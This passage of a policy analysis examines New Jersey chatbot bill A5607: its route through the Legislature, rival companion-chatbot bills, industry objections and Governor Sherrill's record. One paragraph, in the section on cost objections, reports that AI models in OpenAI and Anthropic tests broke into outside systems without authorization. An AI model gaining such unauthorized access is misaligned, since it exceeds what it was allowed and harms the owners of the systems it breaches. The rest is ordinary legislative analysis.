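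If Appropriations approves the bill, it will need 41 votes in the Assembly and then 21 of 40 in the Senate. A bill that passes the Assembly can still die in the Senate, as one limiting the location of new crematories did in the previous session, according to LegiScan's *NJ A5275* (2026), which also covers older bills with the same number.

A5607 does not appear to have a Senate version, and Giella mentions none. The Jersey Vindicator's *Latest New Jersey bills* (2026) matches bills with their identical versions in the other house, and on October 23 none of the 25 newest Senate bills matched A5607. This is weak evidence, because a senator could have introduced a version earlier or later.

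A Senate version would shorten A5607's path. New Jersey can act quickly when both houses have the same bill, as it did with Assembly Bill A4070, which started in Danielsen's committee. The Assembly passed A4070 52–21 on March 23, 2026. The Senate took it up that day without sending it to a committee, substituted it for its own version and passed it 23–14, according to LegiPlex's *New Jersey Assembly Bill A4070* (2026). It became law two days later, seven weeks after its introduction. Without a Senate version, A5607 would ordinarily have to go through a Senate committee, where opponents would have another chance to stop or change it. If senators amended it, the Assembly would have to vote again.

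The session began in January 2026 and ends on January 11, 2028. A bill still pending at the end of 2026 carries over into 2027, so A5607 does not have to pass this winter. New Jersey elects both houses in November 2027, and legislators often pass many bills in the weeks between an election and the end of a session. If A5607 has not passed by the end of the session, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and start over.

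### Other New Jersey bills on chatbots

Several other pending bills would regulate chatbots in New Jersey, mostly more narrowly than A5607.

| Bill | What it covers | Main requirement | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5607 | Chatbots of all kinds | Prevent injuries to users, limit use of chat logs, assess risks monthly | Sent to Assembly Appropriations, October 19 |
| A5090 | Generative AI platforms | Prevent specified harmful conduct | Discussion without a vote, October 19 |
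| A5272 and S4474 | Companion chatbots | Meet safety requirements | Sent to committees in both houses, June |
| A4732 | Companion chatbots | Tell users they are not talking to a human | Sent to a second Assembly committee, March 16 |
| A4730 | Businesses that use AI to deal with consumers | Give notice if a consumer could mistake the AI for a human | Pending in June |

**A5090** would penalize AI platforms $20,000, four times A5607's penalty, for failing to prevent certain harmful conduct, including offenses involving children. Platforms could defend themselves by showing they made reasonable efforts, so the bill resembles a negligence rule with the burden of proof reversed. Only the attorney general could sue, so the 15-year-old could not use the bill to recover her medical costs. It also would not stop a company from selling her chat log.

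If both bills passed, a company that had made reasonable efforts would have a defense to penalties under A5090 but could still be liable for injuries under A5607. Legislators might copy the defense into A5607 as a compromise. Applying it to the civil penalty would sensibly protect a company whose software failed to delete some logs despite good precautions, but applying it to the liability clause would largely undo strict liability, because a careful company could again defeat an injured user's claim.

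**A5272 and S4474** are identical bills that would set safety requirements for companies that operate AI companions. A5272 went to the Assembly Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on June 15, and Senator Paul Moriarty's version, S4474, went to the Senate Commerce Committee on June 18, according to LegiScan's *NJ S4474* (2026). The title limits the bills to companion chatbots, so they probably wouldn't cover the airline's help desk, or perhaps the hospitalized adult's office assistant. Their advantage over A5607 is that they have already been introduced in both houses.

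**A4732** is simpler than the other companion bills. It would require companies to tell users, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, that they are not communicating with a human. The bill's text, reproduced in LegiScan's *NJ A4732* (2026), defines a companion almost as New York's 2025 law does, but it does not share that law's requirement of a plan for users who mention suicide. The penalty is $15,000 per violation, so a company that missed one notice to each of 100 users would owe $1.5 million if a court counted each separately. The bill would not give users a right to sue.

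A5607's sponsors could also borrow from A4732's definition of a user, which covers a person who uses a companion for personal use "within the State". That phrase would settle most of the doubt about A5607's geographic scope.

**A4730** would do more for the airline customer than any of the companion bills. It would make it consumer fraud for a business to let a reasonable person believe that its AI is human without giving notice at the start. Under New Jersey's consumer fraud law, a person who loses money because of a violation receives triple damages and legal fees, according to The National Law Review's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026). If the airline had passed its bot off as human, she could recover $1,800 for her $600 loss. She would also have to show that the missing notice caused the loss, for example that she would have checked the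 refund policy herself if she had known she was talking to software. The airline would not break the rule if a clearly labeled bot gave her the same wrong advice.

A4731, a related bill on licensed professions, would require the state's consumer affairs director to adopt a model policy on professionals' use of AI within six months, using emergency rules if necessary. A5607's sponsors could guard against delay by setting a similar deadline for the attorney general's rules on reducing risks.

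Another bill, A2710, would ban certain AI relationship simulations and let people sue for "emotional, financial, or relational harm" and seek punitive damages, according to BillTrack50. A2710's right to sue could be more useful to a user harmed by one of those products than A5607's data provisions, though A5607 covers far more chatbots.

### Which bill is likeliest to pass?

A companion bill is the most likely to pass in roughly its present form. According to IAPP, the 11 state chatbot laws, and a similar bill then awaiting the governor's signature in Hawaii, all combine a few rules for every user, typically notices and controls on conversations about self-harm, with extra protections for minors. This shared structure does not include strict liability for injuries. A4732 would enact one part of the structure, and A5272 and S4474 could add more of it.

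A4732 also has a Republican among its five sponsors, while all of A5607's sponsors are Democrats. But the companion bills are not moving quickly either. *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions* (Brodner, 2026) reported that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which has A5272, advanced three other AI bills on November 16, on insurance claims, tenant screening and mortgage lending. The committee also discussed a bill on surveillance and automated decisions at work but did not vote on it. The committee is willing to regulate AI, but A5272 has to compete with other bills for its time.

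A5607 and a companion bill could both become law, since a company can both give notices and obey limits on chat logs. Sweeney sponsors A5607 and A4732, so she could propose adding the notice to A5607, which appears to lack it. New Jersey legislators combine bills fairly often. LegiScan's *NJ A5328* (2026) shows that in May, senators merged two versions of the data broker bill that Sherrill later signed.

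Legislators could also split A5607, because the ban on selling chat logs and the two-year limit on keeping them do not depend on the liability clause. Liability clauses have drawn the strongest objections to similar bills elsewhere, so a bill with only the data rules would be easier to pass. But the hospitalized adult and the 15-year-old would then have to argue under existing law that a chatbot is a product.

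### Objections to costs and a patchwork of rules

On the day of the A5607 vote, an Assembly committee also discussed three AI bills from Andrew Macurdy, a first-term Democrat. The bills were A5090; A5089, on labels for AI-generated content; and A5275, which would require certain AI developers to make disclosures to the attorney general. The committee did not vote on them, according to *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models* (Seewald, 2026).

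Jack Ramirez of the New Jersey Business and Industry Association warned that regulation would be "detrimental" to small and medium-sized AI companies. He was most concerned about A5275, because companies that sell nationwide would have to make disclosures specific to New Jersey. He said they might stop offering some products in the state instead. His association prefers a uniform federal framework to a "patchwork" of state rules.

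Some of Ramirez's concerns also apply to A5607, although he was not discussing that bill and his testimony does not show that his association opposes it. A small company could find monthly assessments expensive. A5607 would also cover businesses that only use another company's chatbot, while A5275 is about developers. The patchwork objection is weaker against a time limit on storing logs, because a provider that deletes logs after two years would also comply in a state with a longer limit, unless a rule requires it to keep them.

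Macurdy's argument for his own bills, that companies would "take stronger measures" if civil liability affected their profits, also supports A5607. But his examples were unlike the injuries that prompted A5607. OpenAI disclosed in July that models in a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI development platform, and Anthropic later reported three incidents of unauthorized access during its own tests. A5607 would do little about such break-ins, because the victims were not using the chatbots.

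### Governor Sherrill's record

Sherrill has taken no reported position on A5607. Her decisions on other bills in 2026 suggest she would be open to its data rules, but they offer much less evidence of her views on strict liability.

She signed the data broker law on June 30, the day it passed both houses. Legislators had introduced that bill two days before, but earlier versions dated from January 2024. On August 11 she signed three bills on children and online services, according to New Jersey State Policy Lab's *New Jersey State Policy Updates* (2026). One provides $500,000 for a research center on social media, and another calls for exploring warning labels for online content marketed to children.

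The third, the Kids Code Act, is the most relevant to A5607. It requires online services to give children's accounts the strictest privacy settings by default. It also bans app notifications from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. on school nights and from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on school days. If the act covers the 15-year-old's companion app, the app could not send her a notification from the character at midnight on a school night asking her to come back. Sweeney was one of the act's sponsors, according to the New Jersey Chamber of Commerce's *Trenton Watch* (2026), and EPIC's counsel Suzanne Bernstein supported the design code in written testimony in February. So A5607 shares a sponsor and an advocate with a bill that Sherrill accepted.

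But none of these laws, as described, makes a company pay for injuries it took reasonable care to prevent. A governor can support privacy settings for children but worry that strict liability would drive AI companies away.

If the legislature passes A5607, Governor Sherrill could sign it, reject it, or return it with recommended changes, known as a conditional veto. The legislature can accept those changes by an ordinary majority. Sherrill could use a conditional veto to propose requiring proof of a defect while keeping the rules on chat logs.

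Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The data broker law passed 53–20 in the Assembly and 25–15 in the Senate. If A5607 won the same support, it would pass both houses but fall one vote short of an override in the Assembly and two short in the Senate.
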